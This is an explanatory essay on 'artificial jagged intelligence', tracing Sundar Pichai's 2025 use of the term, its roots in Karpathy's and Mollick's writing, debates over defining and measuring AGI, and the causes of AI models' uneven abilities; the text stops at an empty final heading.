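# "Artificial jagged intelligence": Sundar Pichai's term for AI's uneven abilities

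## What Pichai said and where the phrase came from

Artificial jagged intelligence (AJI) is a label for the current phase of artificial intelligence, in which systems have impressive abilities but fail at some easy tasks. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, used the term in a podcast interview in June 2025, when the host asked him how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI means AI that matches human ability across a broad range of mental tasks, though people who use the term disagree about how broad the range must be and how to measure it.

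Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A developer trains an LLM on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. The finished model has many skills, but they don't go together the way human skills do. Someone who can solve a hard algebra problem can also tell which of two decimals is larger, but in 2024 a leading model might solve the algebra problem and get the decimals wrong. Jaggedness is the degree to which a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. Unevenness alone isn't enough, since people are uneven too, and a fine chess player may be hopeless with money. A model's weak spots surprise users because they aren't where experience with people would lead them to look.

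### The exchange on Fridman's podcast

Computer scientist Lex Fridman released episode 471 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Sundar Pichai* (2025), on 5 June 2025. The discussion of AGI runs from 38:07 to 41:58 in the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. Shortly before it, Fridman asked whether AI progress would hit a wall, and Pichai answered that he and Google's researchers saw plenty of room for further progress.

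Fridman then defined AGI loosely as "human expert level at a lot of the main fields of pursuit", a demanding standard because it compares the machine with experts rather than average adults. He described artificial superintelligence (ASI) as what AGI turns into, presumably quickly, once it can improve itself. He asked when AGI would come and whether 2030 was possible.

Pichai began by saying there was "one other term we should throw in there", AJI. "I don't know who used it first, maybe Karpathy did", he said, referring to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla. Pichai said you can see the progress and what the models can do, but you can also "trivially find" that they make numerical errors or stumble over counting the R's in "strawberry", which he said tripped up most models. "I feel like we are in the AJI phase", he said, describing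 dramatic progress overall, with some things that don't work well.

He turned to 2030 only after that, and first complained that people "constantly move the line" of what counts as AGI. He said he already saw glimpses of it. One came while he was sitting in a Waymo, a driverless car from a company Alphabet owns, as it made its way through a crowded San Francisco street, though he allowed that the car was "sometimes impatient". Another came from Astra, a Google assistant that answers questions about what a phone's camera sees. In a short clip in the episode, one voice asks what a skinny building is doing in the neighbourhood, and another replies that it is a street light. But he also saw things that made it obvious that "we are far from AGI", and he used the word AJI because he had both experiences at once.

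Waymo's abilities were more uneven than Pichai's example suggested. On the day the episode came out, an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco asked him whether he had come by Waymo. Pichai said he would have loved to, but the company was still working on making the cars safe on freeways, and he hoped to ride one all the way from Mountain View a year later (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). The car that had given him a glimpse of AGI while driving among pedestrians could not yet take him on the freeway, which most human drivers would call easier.

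On the podcast, Pichai said he almost felt that the term AGI didn't matter. He felt strongly that progress by 2030 would be dramatic, and that society would by then be dealing with its good and bad side effects "in a big way". He still predicted that AI would "just fall short" of AGI by 2030 and get there slightly afterwards. He recalled that in 2010 the people at DeepMind, the laboratory that Google bought in 2014, were already talking about a 20-year timeframe. His forecast is slightly later than that timeframe implies. He also mentioned that in 2012 the Google Brain team showed a neural network that could identify a picture of a cat.

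Pichai's remarks "far from AGI" and "slightly after" 2030, made two minutes apart, seem inconsistent. They are compatible if "far" refers to ability and he expected ability to grow very fast, as the rest of his answer suggests. But he didn't explain that reasoning, and it would be a mistake to treat the passage as a worked-out forecast.

Pichai called AJI a phase, so he expected it to pass, but he didn't explain why the failures would go away. In this passage he spoke of dramatic progress and did not say that current systems were superhuman at anything. Other people have described jaggedness in those stronger terms. Garson O'Toole, who researches the origins of quotations, described it as a mixture of "superhuman capabilities and pathetic incompetence" in a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026), *Phrase*. The chapter notes to Karpathy's talk *Software Is Changing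 (Again)* likewise describe LLMs as "superhuman in some ways" and fallible in many others. In Pichai's sense, a system is jagged if it is surprisingly good at some things and surprisingly bad at others, even if it doesn't beat the best humans at anything.

### Karpathy's "jagged intelligence"

Pichai's guess about the origin was partly right. On 25 July 2024, Karpathy posted a short text on X, *Jagged Intelligence*, and called the phrase "the word I came up with". He used it to describe what he called the strange and unintuitive fact that the best LLMs could solve complex mathematics problems and "simultaneously struggle with some very dumb problems".

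He gave several examples. Two days earlier, a model had wrongly picked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Models made nonsensical moves at tic-tac-toe. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three; the "strawberry" question that Pichai mentioned is the same test with a different word. In images, models could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

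Karpathy specified that "well" and "badly" meant by human standards. In humans, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together "linearly" from birth to adulthood. "Linearly" is loose, but the correlation is why an employer can infer from one good piece of work that a new colleague can probably handle the next. An employer can't make the same inference about an LLM. Karpathy said it was "not always obvious" which tasks would work and which would fail, though a user could develop some intuition over time.

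Karpathy did not think the flaws were fundamental, but he thought fixing them would take work on every part of the system, not just bigger models. In his view, the largest gap was a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", meaning a model's grasp of what it does and doesn't know, and he blamed training that mostly had models imitate human labellers. In the meantime, he advised people to use LLMs for what they were good at and to keep a human in the loop. Pichai's word "phase" fits this view well, although only Karpathy sketched what would end it.

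According to O'Toole's timeline, Karpathy claimed the phrase in a post at 1:50 pm. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, replied that he and his colleagues had written a paper the year before "calling this the 'jagged frontier' of AI". At 2:13 pm Karpathy answered that he was now doubting himself and that maybe he had come across it. O'Toole concluded that the paper probably inspired the coinage. That seems likely, but the only direct evidence is Karpathy's uncertain memory, and two people could easily have arrived at the metaphor "jagged" separately.

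### The experiment behind the "jagged frontier"

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which Mollick co-wrote, reported an experiment on what happened when skilled professionals used GPT-4, then the most capable model available, for realistic work. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's individual-contributor consultants. Each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it.

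One group of 385 consultants had 90 minutes to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, through 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming and market segmentation to writing a press release. The researchers chose this as work that GPT-4 could do well. The other 373 consultants had to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. For this assignment, the researchers deliberately made the spreadsheet look complete and point to one answer, while details in the interview notes pointed to another. They revised the case several times until consultants could solve it but GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials.

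The results below come from the journal version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
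| Brand case: share with the correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: rated quality of the recommendation (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster. The working paper put the gain in quality at more than 40%, a figure that is still cited. In the journal version, which used three human graders per answer instead of two, the gain is about 30% with GPT-4 alone and 34% with the overview. On the brand case, AI lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points on average across the two AI groups (the journal abstract has "19% less likely", but the drop is in percentage points).

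Consultants who had received the overview did best on the shoe project and worst on the brand case, though the gap between the two AI groups on the brand case was only marginally significant in the working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Consultants who used AI were wrong more often on that case, even though they knew the field well, and graders rated recommendations written with AI more highly whether or not the underlying answer was right.

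This is good evidence that a capable professional can fail to see where a model's competence ends. It is weaker evidence about how jagged GPT-4 was overall. The researchers designed one assignment for the model to do well and the other for it to get wrong, so the experiment can't show how often tasks like the second come up in ordinary work. It also measured people working with AI, not the model alone. It mainly contributed to later discussion the picture of a frontier with some tasks inside it and others outside, where two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides. Dell'Acqua and colleagues define jaggedness in the journal version by comparison with "expectations based on human capabilities", which is close to Karpathy's point about correlated skills.

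### Moravec's paradox

The observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, is much older than LLMs. The best-known version, now called Moravec's paradox, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) noted that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult's level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it evolved recently.

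Moravec's paradox included a rule that reasoning is easy for machines, while perception and movement are hard. Karpathy's examples don't follow this rule. Comparing two decimals and counting letters, which AI models get wrong, are symbolic tasks that computers have done perfectly since the 1950s, while recognising thousands of flowers, which the models can do, is perception. Pichai's Waymo was also doing something hard by Moravec's rule when it made its way through a crowd. Jaggedness keeps the core of the paradox, that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, but drops the rule for predicting where machines will have trouble.

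### What the acronym adds

Karpathy's 2024 post has neither the word "artificial" nor an acronym. "Artificial" adds no information, since the subject was already clearly AI, but it makes the term parallel to AGI. With "jagged" in place of "general", the new term matches the two that Fridman had just defined, so that AJI, AGI and ASI look like successive stages. That suited Pichai because Fridman had asked when AGI would come, and the acronym let Pichai name the current stage without saying either that AGI was here or that it was far off.

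Pichai is not known to have used AJI publicly again. Academics adopted the term but dropped the idea that it names a phase. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats it as an "information problem" in which a model may be very good on average but still hard to use productively if users can't tell where it is reliable. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) use the term for a recurring pattern in large learning systems, which are strong in some areas and brittle in others. They trace this pattern to how training distributes effort, and they treat AJI as a property of a system that need not disappear as systems improve.

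The parallel with AGI also implies that "jagged" and "general" are alternatives, but Mollick had already combined the two words. In April 2025, some weeks before the podcast, he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, yet unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they worked. He said he didn't know whether that made them AGI proper. Pichai, talking about the same generation of models, placed them before AGI.

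## Whether an unevenly able system can count as AGI

Mollick and Pichai mostly agreed about what the models of early 2025 could and couldn't do, but they disagreed about what to call them. This is partly because a capability profile, which lists a system's scores on separate abilities, doesn't include a rule for deciding from those scores whether the system counts as AGI.

Whether an unevenly able system has reached human level depends on how its scores are judged. Suppose a typical person scores 60 on each of five abilities, and a hypothetical system scores 95, 95, 90, 40 and 20. The system reaches human level if the standard is its average score, which is 68, but not if it must match the person on every ability.

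| Rule | Result | Human level reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 68 | Yes |
| Better than people on most abilities | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Average, with no credit for anything above 60 | 48 | No |
| Lowest score (the floor) | 20 | No |

A plain average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That's reasonable if the abilities can substitute for each other, but much less so if the score of 20 is for remembering instructions. If scores above the human level earn no extra credit, they can't offset the low score, and the system no longer passes. Requiring a minimum score in every ability is stricter still, because the system could raise its three best scores to 100 and be no closer to passing.

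The choice of comparison group and the way abilities are divided matter as much as the rule. If the system is compared with experts who score 80, it fails on its average too, though it still beats them on three of the five abilities. If it is compared with the typical person but its weakest ability is split into three, each scored at 20, its average drops to 54 and it is ahead on only three of seven abilities. It then fails every rule in the table, though the system itself hasn't changed. Anyone who announces that AI has or hasn't reached AGI has made these choices, usually without stating them.

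### Consistency and the floor

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, thinks the unevenness shows that AGI has not arrived. In January 2025, he told an interviewer that models were very strong at some things but "surprisingly weak and flawed in other areas". He said an AGI should have "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks" (quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*).

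Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, used Andrej Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence" on a Google podcast. He gave the example of a version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could still slip on high-school mathematics or fail at simple games, according to The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*. After OpenAI described its GPT-5 model as PhD-level in 2025, he said that mistakes in simple counting "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system", Analytics India Magazine reported. In February 2026, he told a summit in New Delhi that consistency was one of three things missing from current systems. The others were continual learning, since most models are effectively frozen after training, and planning over years, according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*.

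Hassabis combines two complaints, one weaker than the other. The weaker is that a model may be good at mathematics and bad at games. Everyone is better at some things than others, so that alone can't disqualify a machine. The stronger is that a model may solve a problem and then fail when someone rewords it. A student who can win an olympiad medal can still add when a sum is worded oddly. A profile with one score per ability doesn't record this kind of failure, since a 90 could mean that the model is competent and misses a few hard cases, or that it makes scattered errors on easy ones. If general intelligence is something you can rely on without checking each new task, a model with scattered errors falls short of it, however high its average score.

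Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). By September he was the laboratory's chair, Alphabet's chief scientist and one of three directors of the new DeepMind Institute. The institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. It concedes that current systems fail at some basic tasks, but adds that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Shane Legg, another director, told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). As of October, Hassabis nevertheless expected AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

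*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's level of AGI as the level of its weakest general ability. The nine Google DeepMind researchers who wrote it, giving their own opinion and not the company's policy, expect AI to remain jagged and see no conflict between that and AGI. If the human level were 60, a system scoring 65, 65, 70, 99 and 99 would pass despite its unevenness, while one scoring 50 on everything would fail despite being perfectly even. Hassabis sets a stricter standard, having argued in New Delhi that a truly general intelligence would not be so uneven.

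A system's weakest abilities matter in practice. Morris and colleagues suggest that a brilliant mathematical reasoner with almost no memory or ability to plan would probably have little effect on society, because most useful work needs some of each. But they also think that a system with some very strong abilities could transform parts of society long before its weakest ones reached the human level. In this, they concede a lot to people who think that threshold is unimportant.

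A floor test gets harder to pass as its list of abilities grows, because adding abilities can only lower the minimum score. Morris and colleagues discuss lists ranging from ten or twenty broad cognitive abilities to a European catalogue of about 14,000 skills, and nobody would do respectably on all 14,000. If ten abilities were unrelated, and half of all people were above the median on each, only about one person in a thousand would be above it on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but most people would still fail. Because people's abilities are uneven too, Morris and colleagues use group averages as the human baseline. That is sensible for measuring how unusual a model's profile is, but most of the group would fail a test that required the group average on every ability. A floor test that ordinary people can pass has to set its mark well below average,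 and how far below is open to dispute.

### General but uneven

Mollick's "Jagged AGI" starts from a different idea of what "general" means. In the passage Willison quotes, Mollick acknowledges that a calculator is also superhuman at some things and useless at others, but he replies that AI already performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. He therefore treats generality as breadth, which a system can have despite bad gaps. His caveat about unreliability is close to Hassabis's complaint about consistency, but Mollick sees the problem as a defect in a general intelligence, while Hassabis sees it as a reason not to call a system AGI.

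Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026 that current LLMs already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their fields span philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. According to Johnson's account of their argument for the University of California, general intelligence needs breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. It does not need perfection or mastery of every task, because no human has either. "The debate often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence", said Chen, the lead author. General intelligence also does not need a human way of thinking, just as people are not considered less intelligent for lacking an octopus's ability to control eight arms independently.

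They described three rising tiers of evidence rather than a single test, similar to the way we judge each other. The lowest is the conversational competence that Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, together with competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. They judged that the best LLMs had met the first two tiers, and they pointed out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. To the objection that LLMs make errors, they replied that humans also have false memories and cognitive biases, often with full confidence.

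Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, similarly asked what a system does rather than what it "is". He wrote that a physicist with a doctorate doesn't need to make a Nobel-winning discovery to count as intelligent.

This argument seems right against anyone who demands perfection, but it is less convincing against Hassabis. We can credit a person with general intelligence on little evidence because human abilities are correlated, as Karpathy described. An LLM's abilities aren't correlated in that way, so we should require more evidence for a machine than for a person, and doing so isn't prejudice. Not having learned something is also different from being unable to learn it. Chen is right that no individual knows everything, but most people could learn a good deal of what they don't know. A model frozen after training can't do that in the same way.

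Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* article starts with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. Some human cognitive tasks involve movement, so this amounts to writing a list of abilities and then removing a weak one. In the five-score example, deleting the 20 raises the average from 68 to 80 and the lowest score from 20 to 40.

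Tim Maudlin made the more radical objection that a big enough look-up table could give the right answers without being intelligent at all, so it matters how a system produces its answers and not just how good they are. If he is right, no profile of test scores, jagged or smooth, could settle the question. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, complained that the *Nature* authors switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The switch matters because "AGI" now carries expectations about work and machine self-improvement that nobody attaches to an ordinary intelligent person.

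### A measured profile

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many colleagues, proposes a score for deciding whether a system is AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on correlations between people's test results. A system must score the full 100 points to count as AGI.

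| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the lowest score stayed at 0 because neither model could learn something new and keep it. It is therefore correct to say both that AI went from a quarter of the way to more than half and that it made no progress on its weakest ability. The number of zeros also fell from four to one, which can't be seen from the total or the lowest score.

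The cap of 10 points per ability works like the third rule in the invented example, so extra knowledge can't make up for weak memory. A system can reach 100 only by getting full marks on everything. Judging it by its average or by its lowest score therefore gives the same answer about when AGI has arrived, and the two differ only in how they measure progress before then. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against trusting the total until a system reaches 100, noting that one with 90 points but none for memory storage would have something like amnesia.

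The choices remain, but they are now explicit. Equal weights count speed as much as reasoning, which is hard to defend except as a way to avoid arguing about the weights. A list drawn from human psychology may also miss what is distinctive about machines, a risk that Morris and colleagues raise about cognitive frameworks in general. Models can also make up for some missing abilities by using tools. For example, a model that writes notes to a file and reads them the next day can do some of what long-term memory does. Hendrycks and colleagues treated such workarounds as masking the gap without closing it, though someone who only wants the work done may not care. Both models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the scores illustrate the method better than they describe current AI.

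### Whether the threshold matters

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Pichai said that the term AGI hardly mattered, then gave a practical example. If AI can make convincing videos, he argued, society needs an agreed way of disclosing which ones are AI-generated. That need arises once video generation is good enough, even if the same system still can't count letters.

In 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also concluded that the AGI label is unimportant, but because they expect change to be slow with or without it, whereas Pichai expects it to be dramatic. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and its effects were immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan expect neither to be true of AGI. They argue that no particular capability threshold has special significance, and that economic effects take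 decades because businesses have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise around them.

They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Some define AGI by its effects, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but a system's effects depend partly on how people use it. Others require humanlike inner workings, which are hard to observe. Jaggedness makes these definitions even less useful, since AI would change the world a great deal before it was humanlike in every respect. The rest rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

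To show how little meeting a definition of AGI might mean, Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3 that can find any information online and run any code. It would be superhuman at chess because it would download a chess engine. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI, but they think it would probably still fail badly at many real-world tasks.

Their argument is strong against treating AGI as a single moment. It is weaker against tracking a system's worst performance, which a business needs to know when deciding whether to leave the system unsupervised. They also allow that one capability, continued self-improvement, might bring a sudden change, and they want early warning of it. But that capability is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

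OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Its president, Greg Brockman, also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had one) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. The threshold had mattered while a contract depended on it, but after that OpenAI could announce an AGI era without specifying where AGI begins.

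### Is AJI a convenient label?

A cynic could say much the same of AJI. The term lets the head of an AI company admit errors that everyone has already seen while keeping the conversation on progress, and calling this a "phase" implies that the errors will pass. The criticism has some merit. Pichai's examples of failure were numerical slips and miscounted letters, which are embarrassing but minor; he didn't mention, say, a confident wrong answer to a medical question. He also gave no test for when the phase would be over, so the label commits him to very little.

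The rest of Pichai's answer doesn't fit the cynical reading well. A few weeks earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that AI companies had "enormous incentives" to declare some near-future system to be AGI, and might face serious consequences if they didn't. Fridman gave Pichai an easy chance to promise AGI by 2030, but Pichai said that we were far from it and that the field would just miss that date. If he had only wanted a flattering term, he could have chosen a better one, "AGI", which OpenAI used at a launch the following year.

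The opposite complaint is that AJI moves the goalposts. Machines now do things that people once thought would require general intelligence, and critics then add requirements, such as counting the R's in "strawberry". Pichai is partly open to this charge. Fridman's definition, expert level in many fields, sets a standard for a system's strongest abilities, so miscounting letters doesn't bear on it. Pichai answered with trivial errors, which switched the standard to the system's weakest abilities, and he didn't acknowledge the change. He complained a minute later that people constantly move the line.

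But Pichai didn't use the switch to put AGI out of reach, since he forecast it for soon after 2030. He also didn't invent the demand for consistency after machines had met the older demands, since Hassabis had asked for it in January, five months before the podcast. The complaint has more force against informal floor tests in general. Whenever developers fix one embarrassing failure, critics can look for another, and with a long enough list of tasks they will find one. The defence is to set the list and the pass mark in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Pichai had done neither when he made his forecast, so even in 2031 people could look at the same system and disagree about whether he had been right.

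## What causes the unevenness and whether it is shrinking

Whether jaggedness is only a phase, as Pichai called it, depends on its causes. One is fairly easy to work around. The others come from how developers train these models, which also produces the models' strengths.

### Letters the model never receives

An LLM receives text as tokens, usually common words or pieces of words, rather than as individual letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. If it cuts "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model gets two numbers, and neither shows how many R's the word contains. The model can still learn spellings, since its training text includes dictionaries and people spelling out their names, but it has to recall them as facts. It then has to count the letters, a step early chatbots tended to skip. A model that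 first writes the word out as separate letters has a token for each one and can count those.

The mistake over 9.11 and 9.9 probably has a similar source. A tokenizer typically separates the digits at the decimal point, which leaves an 11 to compare with a 9. Training text also contains many software versions and numbered headings in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. How much each contributes is uncertain. Tokenization explains only a small part of jaggedness, and it can't explain why a model failed to detect that two circles overlapped.

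### Dense and thin training data

A model gets the most practice at whatever is most common in its training text. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) gives chess as an example. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy thinks this was mainly because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data. If he is right, one decision about training data created a peak in chess ability that some people mistook for a general rise in ability.

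Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that models are unreliable at abilities that the training data barely record. For example, people seldom write down the moment when they notice that they are on the wrong track. The researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models could code a board with draggable pieces, but most often they filled it with impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The app had imported a chess library that could have caught the error. Mineault and colleagues note that a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would check that the puzzles worked.

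The test was informal, and they expected that later models might pass it. Their explanation is plausible, but showing that the data lack something doesn't show that adding it would fix the fault.

Thin coverage also matters when a familiar problem changes slightly. In a *Yale Review* essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant details. School problems rarely include a number the pupil should ignore, so a model trained mainly on them may well subtract the five.

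### Rewards for answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes after this initial training. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its steps. A program then compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the model's code against tests. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Karpathy (2025) writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that models trained this way learned on their own to break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back when something failed.

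RLVR also allows much longer training than human ratings do, because a model can't easily get a high score from the checker without solving the problem. Karpathy thinks most of the progress in 2025 came from developers using RLVR to train models of about the same size for far longer. Ability then "spikes" in mathematics, code and related areas. There is no comparable checker for a business strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail.

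By April 2026 he had added that the developer must also care about the task. The summary of his talk, which an LLM drafted and he read before posting, gives a rough formula in which the size of a spike depends on verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. Nobody can calculate this, but multiplying the factors means that a task close to zero on any one of them gets no spike. Letter-counting, for example, is about as easy to check as a task can be, but it had almost no economic value, at least until the failures became embarrassing.

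If that is right, many of the weaknesses reflect developers' priorities, which can change. Karpathy thinks almost anything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of LLMs to judge writing. But training on checkable tasks also makes progress harder to measure, because benchmarks are checkable by design and developers can train on tasks that closely resemble them. By the end of 2025, Karpathy had largely stopped trusting benchmark scores.

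### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, J. For each task, they subtract the human mean from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result, z, says how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human mean. They clip it at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one enormous peak can't dominate. J is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

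J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. A system that is equally far above people on everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is equally far below.

The worked example uses the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

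| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual reasoning score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Mathematics, z | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning, z | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. Gemini 3 Pro was better at both, but it gained about five times as much in visual reasoning as in the other task, so its profile became smoother.

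Morris and colleagues offered this as an illustration of the method, and it can't support much more than that, because it covers only two tasks and the human groups differ. Strong mathematics pupils sit the AIME, while the puzzle scores come from a broader sample. Most ordinary adults would score close to zero on the AIME. Compared with them, both models would probably hit the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would start much higher but still fall, from about 2.0 for the older model to about 1.3 for the newer one.

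The tests also have ceilings, with a perfect score worth only 2.50 standard deviations on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had about half a standard deviation left to gain in mathematics and more than two and a half in visual reasoning, so any large improvement was almost bound to make it look smoother. Clipping has the same effect on tests without a ceiling, because a system could go from 3 standard deviations above people to 30 without changing J.

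### Why better coverage may not change the shape

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans reaches a less hopeful result. He compares a model to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can answer correctly. Between pylons, the model has to fill in from its nearest known answers, and longer spans are riskier. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average that someone crossing experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who will accept an average of up to 6 metres would decide to cross based on the figure of 5, then experience an average above their limit.

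Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This halves both the risk and the experienced average, which falls to 3.4 metres. The user still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, and the bridge is as uneven as before relative to its average.

Gans's full model replaces the alternating spans with pylons scattered at random, at the same average density everywhere (a Poisson process). The experienced gap is then always twice the average gap. This assumes that scaling up a model multiplies the density of its knowledge equally everywhere, but developers don't have to work that way. Adding one pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span reduces the average gap to 3.3 metres and the experienced gap to 3.6, so the bridge is almost even. If the pylon goes in the 2-metre span instead, the experienced gap is still 6.6 metres. Fixing letter-counting is like the first choice, and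 more RLVR on mathematics is like the second. Gans treats evening out the gaps as a separate investment from scale, so his result shows what scale alone would do.

Gans's measure and J can also give different results for the same system. If the spans shrink from 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4, the difference between them halves, so an absolute measure such as J would show a smoother profile, while Gans's relative measure would show no change. A user who only needs spans under 6 metres should care more about the absolute lengths.

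Mineault and colleagues found a partial parallel in data on long software tasks, which researchers rate by how long people take to do them. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos model, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time stayed at roughly a fifth of that, so success kept falling off in the same pattern as tasks got longer. For people the ratio is about one twenty-fifth, which means their success falls off much more gradually. Mineault and colleagues think this is because people notice their mistakes and recover. The comparison covers the length of tasks, not their variety, so it doesn't test Gans's model directly.

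### Peaks and failures in late 2026

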